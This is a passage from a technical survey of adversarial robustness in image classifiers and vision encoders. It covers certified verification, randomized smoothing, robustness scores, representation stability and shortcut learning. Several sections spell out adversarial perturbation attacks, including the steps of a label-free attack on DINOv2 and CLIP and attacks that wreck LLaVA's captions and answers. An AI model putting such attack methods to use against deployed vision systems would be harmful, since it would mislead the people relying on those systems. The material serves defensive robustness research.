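A classifier can have a large certified radius on an image even if it relies entirely on a shortcut. The classifier that recognises cows by average greenness has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1/√1,024 = 1/32 on images of 32 by 32 pixels. If the average greenness of a pasture image is 0.2 above the threshold, its certified radius is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4, about fifteen times the largest radius at which Hu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks.

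### Bounds propagated through the layers

One can also prove stability for a network not designed for such proofs by tracking the whole set of perturbed images through it. The aim is to find a lower bound on the margin between the correct class and each other class that holds for every perturbed image. If all these bounds are positive, no perturbation within the budget changes the decision.

The simplest version keeps an interval for each activation. At the input, each pixel's interval is centred on its original value and has half-width ε. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns centres c and half-widths r into

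c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with every sign made positive. The usual nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval.

Intervals forget that all activations depend on the same image. Suppose that the input is a single number x, that the budget lets it range from −1 to 1, and that the margin is

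m = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.3

The true minimum of m is 0.3, at x = 0, so the decision is stable. Interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x) between 0 and 1 and −0.5x between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives only m ≥ −0.2, too weak a bound to prove stability. The bound is loose because it combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with −0.5x = −0.5, which requires x = 1.

Linear relaxation keeps the dependence on x by placing each activation between two straight lines instead of two constants. If x can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

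αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) for any α between 0 and 1

With α = 0.5, the bound becomes m ≥ 0.5x − 0.5x + 0.3 = 0.3, which is exact. With α = 0 or α = 1, it is −0.2 again. The verifier α,β-CROWN chooses these slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can only loosen it.

If no choice of slopes is enough for a proof, the verifier splits the problem into cases. For x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is x and the margin is 0.5x + 0.3, which is at least 0.3. For x < 0, ReLU(x) is zero and the margin is −0.5x + 0.3, which is more than 0.3. The verifier must use each case's condition when it calculates the bound, since 0.5x + 0.3 would fall to −0.2 if x could still be −1. The β in the verifier's name stands for the technique that includes these conditions in the bounds. This search, called branch and bound, splits a case further only if its bound is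 still negative, and given enough time it ends in a proof or a counterexample. But 50 undecided ReLUs can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, describe verification as NP-complete and slow.

Each of these proofs covers only one network, one image and one perturbation budget. In practice, they succeed mostly on small networks whose training has kept the propagated bounds tight.

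### The verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020, using the same problems and equally priced hardware. Each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN won the main track with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples and gave no wrong answers. They observe that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bounds computed on graphics processors, combined with branch and bound.

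α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, as it has every year since 2021. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools, with Vibecheck in second place and PyRAT in third. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The share of instances a tool solves isn't a measure of robust accuracy, because contributors to several benchmarks removed images that a simple method could verify. For one benchmark, they also removed images on which PGD could fool the network. The networks are also generally small. The vision transformers here have about 70,000 weights, while such networks often have hundreds of millions. One ImageNet network has 138 million weights, but it accounts for only 18 instances, and some of those perturb a single pixel.

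Verifiers can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition doesn't yet require tools to output proofs that another program could check. One benchmark therefore contains hidden counterexamples that gradient attacks tend to miss, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. SobolBox shows the danger of relying on samples instead of proofs. It samples the network's outputs and reports a property as proved if the range it found contains no violation. In 2025, 55 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample under the strict rules. The number rose to 437 when the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth.

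That sensitivity arises because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round, a mismatch that affects sound tools as well. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. A proof with almost no margin may therefore not hold when the network runs on a particular chip.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the analysis of layers altogether, at the price of changing the classifier. Start with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the image. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often:

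g(x) = the class c with the largest probability that f(x + η) = c, where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far x can move before g changes its answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class under the noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

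R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) ≈ −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof considers the worst possible base classifier with these probabilities, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the correct side, this boundary must lie 1.28σ = 0.64 from the image. Shifting the image 0.3 towards the boundary leaves 75% of the noisy copies on the correct side. A shift of 0.64 leaves half, so the majority is lost. The formula is tight because, for any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same probabilities makes g change its answer.

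Tolerance of noise certifies stability only against perturbations much smaller than the noise, which is why the horse classifier could tolerate noise easily and still fail under a worst-case perturbation of equal size. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 28, over forty times the certified radius of 0.64. Noise with σ = 8/255 is about as long as the worst-case perturbation at that budget, 1.74, but even if 99.9% of the noisy copies keep their label, R is only about 0.10.

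The guarantee applies only to g. The base classifier f may be as fragile as any standard network, and it may even label the clean image differently from g. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which means running f on many noisy copies of each image.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network either, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling and insert a lower confidence bound into the formula. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.933, which gives R = 0.75 at σ = 0.5. If 10,000 copies all receive the same label, the bound on p_A rises to 0.9993 and R to 1.6. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, usually at most 0.1%. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical. They add that most tests have been limited to 1,000 images or fewer because each image requires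 thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes.

In return, f can be a network of any size and design. Smoothing was the first method to certify classifiers on full-size ImageNet images. Raising σ adds noise, which allows a larger radius but destroys more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using a classifier with 44% clean accuracy.

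### Certified accuracy beside attacked accuracy

The table gives leading certified results for deterministic methods, with the early smoothing results for comparison. All accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
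| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 57 | 37 |
| α,β-CROWN (Ladner and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 |
| α,β-CROWN (Ladner and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 |

On ImageNet at a radius of 1, smoothing in 2019 certified more images than the best Lipschitz network of 2026, though smoothing's certificates hold only with high probability. The high figures on CIFAR-10 are for small radii. A perturbation of length 108/255, or about 0.42, changes each of an image's 3,072 values by just under 2/255 if it is spread evenly.

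The last row can be compared with RobustBench results at the same budget, 8/255. The top network on that leaderboard keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack, about twice the certified 35.49% and higher than the certified network's accuracy on clean images. Because these are different networks, the gap doesn't measure how loose the proofs are. The certified network comes from a benchmark in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. It left 134 of them undecided, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. Attacks alone can't establish such a narrow range for the leading network.

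The difference comes mainly from training. Keeping a network easy to verify greatly reduces its accuracy, and the networks that do best under attack have no proofs of stability. If the attacks used to test them are nearly as strong as possible, those networks are far more stable than any network certified at this perturbation budget.

Undecided images can also make it unclear which of two certified networks is more stable. At 2/255, the network in the table has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided, so its robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided, so its robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. These ranges overlap, so either network may be the more stable one.

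### Scores from margins and gradients

CLEVER and linearized robustness both imitate the Lipschitz certificate. Linearized robustness treats the network as linear around the image. For each wrong class j, it divides the margin by the length of the margin's gradient and keeps the smallest result:

min over j of (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇ₓ(z_y − z_j)‖

This estimate is the exact distance to the decision boundary for a linear classifier, but it can be too high or too low for a deep network because the gradient may grow or shrink a short distance from the image.

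To allow for this, CLEVER samples many points around the image, records the largest gradients and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient in the whole neighbourhood. This estimate replaces K in the formula for the certified radius. Unlike a true K, an estimate from samples can be too small, and the score can then exceed the distance at which the decision changes. Gradient masking is an extreme case. For the horse classifier with a rounded score, the gradient is zero at practically every sampled point, so the estimated K is zero and the CLEVER score is infinite.

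### Structural Gradient Alignment

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, proposed a score that uses no margin and no distance. Structural Gradient Alignment, or SGA, rests on the hypothesis that the gradients of robust networks follow the visible structure of an image, while those of fragile networks are more scattered. It proceeds as follows:

1. Take an unlabelled public photograph, which needn't resemble the images the model is meant for. The experiments used faces and scenes.
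2. Run the model and treat its own answer as the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, once.
4. Replace each gradient value with its sign, optionally setting the smallest values to zero, and merge the three colour channels into one grey picture.
5. Turn the photograph grey as well, and smooth both pictures in the same way.
6. Mark the pixels with the strongest edges in each picture, for example the top 5%.
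7. Measure how well the two sets of marked pixels, A and B, coincide, and average the result over all photographs.

The Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), measures the overlap between two sets of marked pixels. If each picture has 2,500 marked pixels and 500 of them coincide, the coefficient is 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2. Sets of that size placed at random in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels would score about 0.05.

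Wang and colleagues tested 38 models in four pools: two of image classifiers, one of models that match images to text, and one of five models that answer questions about images. They measured how often SGA ranked two models from the same pool in the same order as an attack did, mostly PGD with 50 steps and one start. With ten photographs per model, SGA's average agreement with the attack was 83.72%, compared with 74.34% for linearized robustness and 50% for guessing. Part of SGA's lead comes from the question-answering models, for which the older scores are not designed. On the other three pools, CLEVER reached 81.3% and SGA about 87%.

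SGA is much faster than an attack. It ranked 14 classifiers in 18.2 seconds on one graphics processor, using ten photographs for each, whereas AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to test a single model on 1,000 images. Per model and image, SGA took about 0.13 seconds and AutoAttack about 19 seconds, a factor of about 150. The rest of the saving comes from using ten images per model instead of 1,000.

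SGA has settings for which gradient values to keep, the smoothing, the edge threshold and the measure of overlap, and Wang and colleagues considered 4,608 combinations. For the 83.72% figure, they chose the combination that spread the models' scores most widely, which requires no knowledge of which models are robust. Calibrating the choice on a few models whose order was known raised agreement to 85.36%. Using the full correct order to choose raised it to 97.82%, but this is little evidence of the method's potential. Five models can be ordered in only 120 ways, so one of the 4,608 combinations may well give the correct order by luck.

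To test the hypothesis itself, they moved the gradient values to random positions, which destroys the spatial pattern but keeps the values. Average agreement fell to 62.08%, so much of the agreement depends on the pattern. But for classifiers tested with ℓ2 attacks and photographs of faces, agreement fell only from 97% to 89%, so most of the ranking there must come from something other than alignment with the picture.

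### From a score to stability

An SGA score ranks models that share a task, a norm and a budget, but it can't be read as a distance or an accuracy. Wang and colleagues make no claim about comparisons between pools. An agreement of 87% among 14 classifiers means that SGA orders about 12 of the 91 pairs differently from the reference. The reference ranking comes from attacks and is not itself the true order. One model came first of seven under PGD and usually fifth under SGA, and the experiment doesn't show which ranking is closer to the truth.

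The link between alignment and robustness is empirical, and Wang and colleagues call a general theoretical connection an open challenge. The horse classifier shows that no such connection can hold without further assumptions. If we subtract 0.49 from its score on every image, a photograph that scored 0.5 now scores 0.01, and the ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change the answer shrinks from about 4/255 to less than a tenth of one brightness step. The signs of the gradient at that photograph don't change, so the SGA score stays the same if SGA is set to keep all of them. If we instead round the original score, the classifier is as stable as before, but its gradient no longer marks any edges and SGA falls to zero. Real networks may differ from one another in more orderly ways than these, which would explain why alignment and robustness agreed in the experiments, but a new training method or an unusual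 component could break the pattern without warning.

Wang and colleagues recommend SGA as a first screening before attacks or proofs, and the evidence supports that use. There is weaker evidence that a high score means a network has learned the right features. Step 6 takes edges from the whole photograph, so a gradient that traced the line between pasture and sky would raise the score in the same way as one that traced the cow.

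## Stability of the representation as distinct from the decision

Robust accuracy and the certified radius both describe the network's final answer. One can also ask how far a perturbation moves the representation φ(x), the vector from which the final layer computes that answer. For a budget ε, the largest possible movement is

M(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖

The representation is stable at x if M(x), the largest change in the representation that an allowed perturbation can cause, is small. This change is usually measured by Euclidean length, regardless of which norm limits the perturbation. The definition needs no label or list of classes. In practice, M(x) has to be estimated with an attack, which can underestimate it but not overestimate it.

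### When the two come apart

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, and the final layer has weights (1, 0) and answers "cow" if the score is positive. An image with the representation (0.2, 5) has a score of 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 5 = 0.2. A perturbation that lowers the first number by 0.3 gives a score of −0.1 and changes the answer. A perturbation that lowers the second number by 10 moves the representation about 33 times as far, but the score stays at 0.2 and the answer doesn't change.

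The scale of the representation is also arbitrary. If we multiply every representation by 100 and divide the final weights by 100, all the scores stay the same, but the movement M(x) is 100 times as large. We therefore have to compare the movement with the margin and the final weights.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, give a bound that does this. Let y be the chosen class and j a rival, with scores z_y and z_j and weight rows W_y and W_j. A perturbation changes the margin z_y − z_j by the dot product of W_y − W_j with the movement of the representation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. The decision therefore can't change if

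M(x) < min over j ≠ y of (z_y − z_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

This condition is the Lipschitz certificate from the previous section, applied to the final layer alone. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.2 / 1 = 0.2. A movement of 10 in the second number violates the condition but doesn't change the decision, because the bound is calculated for movement in the worst direction. A small M(x) therefore guarantees a stable decision, but when M(x) is large the decision may or may not be stable.

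Nern and colleagues tested the condition on encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet or on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, after training new linear heads for other image datasets. Every image that met the condition kept its label under attack. But when they moved the ImageNet encoder to CIFAR-10 or to small pictures of clothing, almost no test images met the condition. They also proved that the average rise in loss under attack is at most the average M(x) times a factor that depends on the final weights. In six pairings of encoder and task, the measured rise was 12 to 55 times smaller than this bound.

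Penalising large final weights reduced the damage without changing the encoder. In one pairing, the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46, while the average M(x) stayed at 0.98. Some of that improvement may be due to scale, since halving all the weights tends to shrink differences in loss without changing any decisions.

### One encoder, many tasks

For a classifier trained and used as a single unit, only the decision matters. The distinction between a stable representation and a stable decision matters more for encoders that many systems share. Developers often freeze such an encoder and train only a head for their own task. Two examples are OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without captions or labels.

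Whoever publishes the encoder can't know the weights of those heads. In the two-number example, a head with weights (0, 1) would keep its answer after the fall of 0.3 and change it after the fall of 10, the reverse of what the "cow" head does. Robust accuracy measured with one head is therefore little evidence of robust accuracy with another, whereas a small M(x) means that the answer stays the same for every head whose margin is large enough relative to its weights.

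*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between the stability of the representation and that of the decision, using a small DINOv2 encoder with two heads. One head classified the object in a photograph, and the other did segmentation, which labels every pixel. An attack on the segmentation head cut the segmentation score (the overlap with the correct regions) from 81.4% to 9.2%, but classification accuracy only fell from 96.3% to 40.6%. An attack on the classification head did more damage to the other task, cutting the segmentation score to 19.8% and classification accuracy to zero. The typical change per pixel value was about 2.5 steps out of 255.

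### Attacks without labels

To damage all the heads at once, Pulfer and colleagues attacked the representation itself. Their measure of movement is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The attack works as follows:

1. Run the encoder on a set of ordinary images and average their representations to get a mean vector μ.
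2. Compute φ(x) − μ for the image under attack.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between φ(x + δ) − μ and φ(x) − μ, and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Change the pixels so as to lower the similarity, and project the result back into the budget, as in PGD.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, 50 times in all.

Subtracting the mean matters because some encoders' representations share a large common part. Without the subtraction, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting a mean of (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. The search should start from a slightly altered image, because the similarity is at its maximum at the unaltered image and its gradient there is therefore zero in exact arithmetic.

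DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and computes one vector for each patch and one for the whole image. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the patch vectors, classification accuracy fell to 0.1% and segmentation to 11.6%, almost as low as under attacks built for each task. Attacking only the whole-image vector lowered them less, to 7.9% and 19.2%. The measured stability of an encoder's representation therefore depends on which activations one counts as part of it.

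The same method reduced CLIP's accuracy on a version of ImageNet from 55.95% to 0.03%. In this test, CLIP classifies a photograph by finding the class description with the most similar vector. The method also made DINOv2 encoders of four sizes much worse at finding other photographs of the same building. On the easy queries, their precision fell from between 82% and 88% to between 0.6% and 7.4%, with the largest encoder at 7.4%.

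A developer who adapts a public encoder may inherit its vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. Perturbations computed on the original DINOv2 reduced accuracy to 10.4% when the encoder had been lightly fine-tuned, by adding small trainable matrices to the frozen weights. When all the weights had been fine-tuned, accuracy under the same perturbations was 92.4%. However, the fully fine-tuned encoder may be no more stable than the lightly fine-tuned one, because perturbations computed on the original model are a weak test of an adapted one.

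An older attack moves the representation to a chosen place. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image and an unrelated guide image and searched for the image I that solves

minimise ‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖² subject to ‖I − source‖∞ ≤ 10/255

The altered image looks like the source to a person, but its representation resembles that of the guide. Across 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the network never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's label, although the search did not use labels. In 71% of the pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training representations. Sabour and colleagues also used two statistical tests to check whether the new representations were detectably unusual, and found them as typical of the representations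 around them as those of ordinary photographs are.

If a perturbation gives a picture of a dog the same representation as a picture of a lorry, no head can classify both correctly, however it is trained. This is worse than a large shift in an arbitrary direction, which does not affect a head that gives that direction no weight.

### Measures of movement

Euclidean distance has no natural scale, as the multiplication by 100 showed, so a distance of 3 in one encoder can't be compared with a distance of 3 in another. Cosine similarity removes the scale but also ignores any change in the vector's length. That is harmless for CLIP's own classification, which uses only directions, but not for systems that use the unnormalized vector, as many models that answer questions about images do.

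When every representation is rescaled to length 1, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity carry the same information, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × the cosine similarity. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a third measure for that setting, DivergenceRadius, which is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the representations of many altered versions of one image. A radius of 0 means that the representation did not change, and the maximum is 1.

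DivergenceRadius differs from the corresponding Euclidean measure, half the largest distance between any two versions, when the versions scatter in several directions. For example, three vectors of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle are spread as widely as they can be. Their DivergenceRadius is 1, while the Euclidean measure is only 0.87. The gain is modest, because by Jung's theorem, a classical result about enclosing balls, DivergenceRadius can never be more than about 1.41 times the Euclidean measure.

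Liu and colleagues measured the radius for ordinary edits such as compression and blurring, at five strengths each. Which encoder was more stable depended on the edit. Under JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for a CLIP encoder of the same size, but under defocus blur it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so the radius predicted the loss of accuracy well. It is unknown whether this would hold for adversarial perturbations, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work. The radius measures the size of the movement, so it could be a poor guide when an attacker chooses the direction.

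Similarity indices such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare whole collections of images. CKA measures whether images that were close together in the representation before the perturbation are still close afterwards. It equals 1 if one set of representations is a shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. This makes CKA useful for comparing two different networks, whose coordinates need not match, but a poor test of stability for a fixed head. If an attack changes the sign of the first number in every two-number representation, all distances between images stay the same and CKA is 1, but the "cow" head gives the opposite answer for every image.

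None of these measures takes the head into account. In the original example, the cosine similarity is 0.998 after the fall of 0.3 that changes the answer, but −0.997, close to the minimum of −1, after the fall of 10 that does not change the answer.

Shifts in a model's representation can also help detect attacks. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* that perturbations computed against other classifiers shift CLIP's representation in a fairly consistent direction. A simple detector based on that shift ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one 94% of the time for the fast gradient sign method, but only 66% of the time for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes smaller changes. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector.

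### Captions and answers under attack

Many models that describe images or answer questions about them consist of a vision encoder, a small connecting layer and a language model. The encoder is usually far smaller than the language model, so attacking only the encoder takes little compute. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, attacked the encoder of PaliGemma, a model of this kind from Google, at a budget of 3/255. They again minimised cosine similarity, without running the language model.

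With PGD, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 77.1% to 51.8%, and on yes-or-no questions from 95.9% to 82.4%. A different attack, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image, lowered accuracy to 32.7% and 71.0%. Guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so 71.0% is less impressive than it sounds.

Attacks that also use the language model do more damage. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) ran such attacks on LLaVA, an open model that combines CLIP with the language model Vicuna. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how well the wording matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. At a perturbation size of 8/255, their strongest attack reduced the average captioning score from 100.3 to 1.1 and accuracy on questions from 54.6% to zero.

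### Robust encoders and what they cost

The obvious repair is to replace the encoder with a more stable one. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a way to do so without retraining anything else. Their method, FARE, starts from CLIP and fine-tunes it to minimise

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_original(x)‖²

where φ_original is the encoder before fine-tuning. The loss keeps perturbed images close to the place where the original CLIP put the clean image. It limits M(x), and it also leaves the clean representations roughly where they were, so that existing heads still work. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most twice the distance between the old and new representations, divided by the length of the longer of the two. Training needs no labels and takes two passes through ImageNet, about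 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

In their tests on LLaVA with perturbations of size 4/255, attacks lowered the captioning score on one standard collection from 115.5 to 3.1 with the original CLIP, and from 102.4 to 40.9 with FARE. TeCoA, an earlier method that fine-tunes CLIP to classify perturbed ImageNet pictures correctly, scored lower than FARE on both clean images (88.3) and attacked ones (35.3).

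Malik and colleagues compared more encoders and retrained LLaVA with each one. The table shows average CIDEr over two captioning datasets and average accuracy (%) over four question-answering datasets, all under perturbations of up to 8/255. The single attack uses one reference caption or answer. The ensemble uses several, then attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. Sim-CLIP is related to FARE and also stays close to the original CLIP. The AdvXL encoders were adversarially trained on image–text pairs from the web, and the G version was then adversarially trained further on ImageNet.

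| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, single attack | Captions, ensemble | Questions, clean | Questions, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
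| AdvXL-CLIP-L, web pairs only | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXL-CLIP-L, with adversarial training of the language side | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

FARE lowers the clean captioning score by about 13 points and keeps 13 points under the ensemble, compared with 39 under the single attack. AdvXL-CLIP-L lowers the clean score by only four points and keeps 41.6 under the ensemble. Malik and colleagues think the requirement to stay close to the original CLIP limits how stable FARE and Sim-CLIP can become. That is plausible, but AdvXL-CLIP-L also had far more adversarial training on far more images, and the comparison can't separate the two causes. The ViT-B/16's poor results are similarly ambiguous, since that encoder is smaller than the others and was also trained without text.

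FARE's effect on accuracy without an attack varied between tasks, which the averages don't show. Accuracy on questions about writing in the image fell from 42.9% to 31.0%, while accuracy on one collection of photographs taken by blind people didn't fall. Stability against small pixel changes may be harder to combine with reading small letters than with recognising large objects.

Adversarially training the rest of the system can't make up for a fragile encoder. When Malik and colleagues kept the ordinary CLIP encoder and adversarially trained only the connecting layer and the language model, the captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the ensemble attack was zero. One would expect this if attacks can move one image's representation close to another's, as they did in the experiments of Sabour and colleagues.

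Malik and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the features of clean and attacked images after the connecting layer. It averaged 0.53 with CLIP and about 0.95 with their most robust model. Yet that model's captioning score falls by more than half under the ensemble attack. A similarity of 0.95 still allows an angle of 18 degrees between the features, and the attack optimises the direction of the change for its effect on the caption.

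Newer fine-tuning methods have improved on FARE only slightly. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports gains of 1.8 CIDEr points and 1.4 percentage points of question accuracy at 8/255. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested classification, segmentation and question answering on naturally occurring difficult images and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases, a weakness that tests on clean benchmark images can miss.

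### Turning representations back into pictures

If a small perturbation can't move a robust representation far, an image should have to change visibly before its representation matches that of a different image. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They took the objective of Sabour and colleagues, removed the limit on the size of the change, and applied it to two networks of the same design, one with standard training and one with adversarial training in the ℓ2 norm.

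With the standard network, the search matched the target's representation while the picture still looked much like the starting one, but with the robust network, the picture turned into something recognisably like the target. This also worked when the search started from random noise, and for targets from classes absent from the training data. When Engstrom and colleagues again limited the size of the changes, they couldn't closely match the target's representation on the robust network until they allowed changes much larger than the budget used in its training. They also raised single activations of the robust network as far as they could, and patterns such as stripes appeared in the picture.

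They concluded that robust representations behave more like a description of the picture in terms a person would use. The experiment supports the narrower claims that adversarial training reduces M(x) well beyond the training budget, at least against this search, and that the representation keeps enough information to rebuild an image's main visible contents.

It is weaker evidence that standard representations lack that information. Many images can share one representation, and a search on a standard network stops at a matching image near its starting point, which need not look like the target. Other inversion methods favour natural-looking images, and Sabour and colleagues had used one of them to reconstruct recognisable images from a standard network.

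Inversion also does not reveal which features decide the label. The representation of a cow on a pasture may encode both the cow and the grass, and a successful inversion would then show both, whether the final layer gave all its weight to the cow or to the grass, because the search uses φ but not W.

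## Shortcut features and how reliance on them is measured

Testing which features determine the label a network assigns requires different methods from testing stability. It also requires a definition of "shortcut" that doesn't assume in advance which features the network relies on.

### Rival definitions

A decision rule is any way of assigning labels to inputs. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that fits the training data and works on new data from the same source, but fails on data gathered under other conditions, where the intended rule still works.

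"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules can tell them apart, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A small network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Test pictures with the original arrangement could not have exposed this, because all three rules succeed on them. Similarly, a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays worked well at several hospitals but poorly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

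This definition leaves open which change of conditions counts. Grass never fails as a cue for cows if all future photographs come from pastures.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) write in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field has no unified definition of a shortcut, and they list three in use. The first, described above, defines a shortcut as a feature that fails when conditions change. The second defines it as any feature whose correlation with the label is not causal. These two definitions usually agree, but a falling barometer is a shortcut only under the second, because it predicts storms almost everywhere without causing them. The third equates shortcuts with adversarially brittle features, an idea from the literature on non-robust features.

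If "shortcut" means "brittle", as in the third definition, then every network that a small perturbation can fool relies on shortcuts by definition, and no experiment could test whether instability is a sign of shortcut reliance. Grass would also no longer count as a shortcut, since the greenness classifier described earlier relies on it and is stable. The first definition avoids both problems because it doesn't mention perturbations.

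Li and colleagues add a fourth definition, which compares two features on pairs of inputs where they conflict. Take a set of coloured digits in which the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and colour usually matches the answer. Some pairs have the same true label but different colours, and others have the same colour but different labels. For each kind of pair, compute

S = (share of pairs that get the same answer) − (share of pairs with the same true label)

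The shortcut bias towards colour is (S for same-colour pairs − S for different-colour pairs) / 2. A network that uses only colour scores 1 on same-colour pairs and −1 on different-colour pairs, so its bias is 1. A network that uses only the digit scores 0 on both, so its bias is 0.

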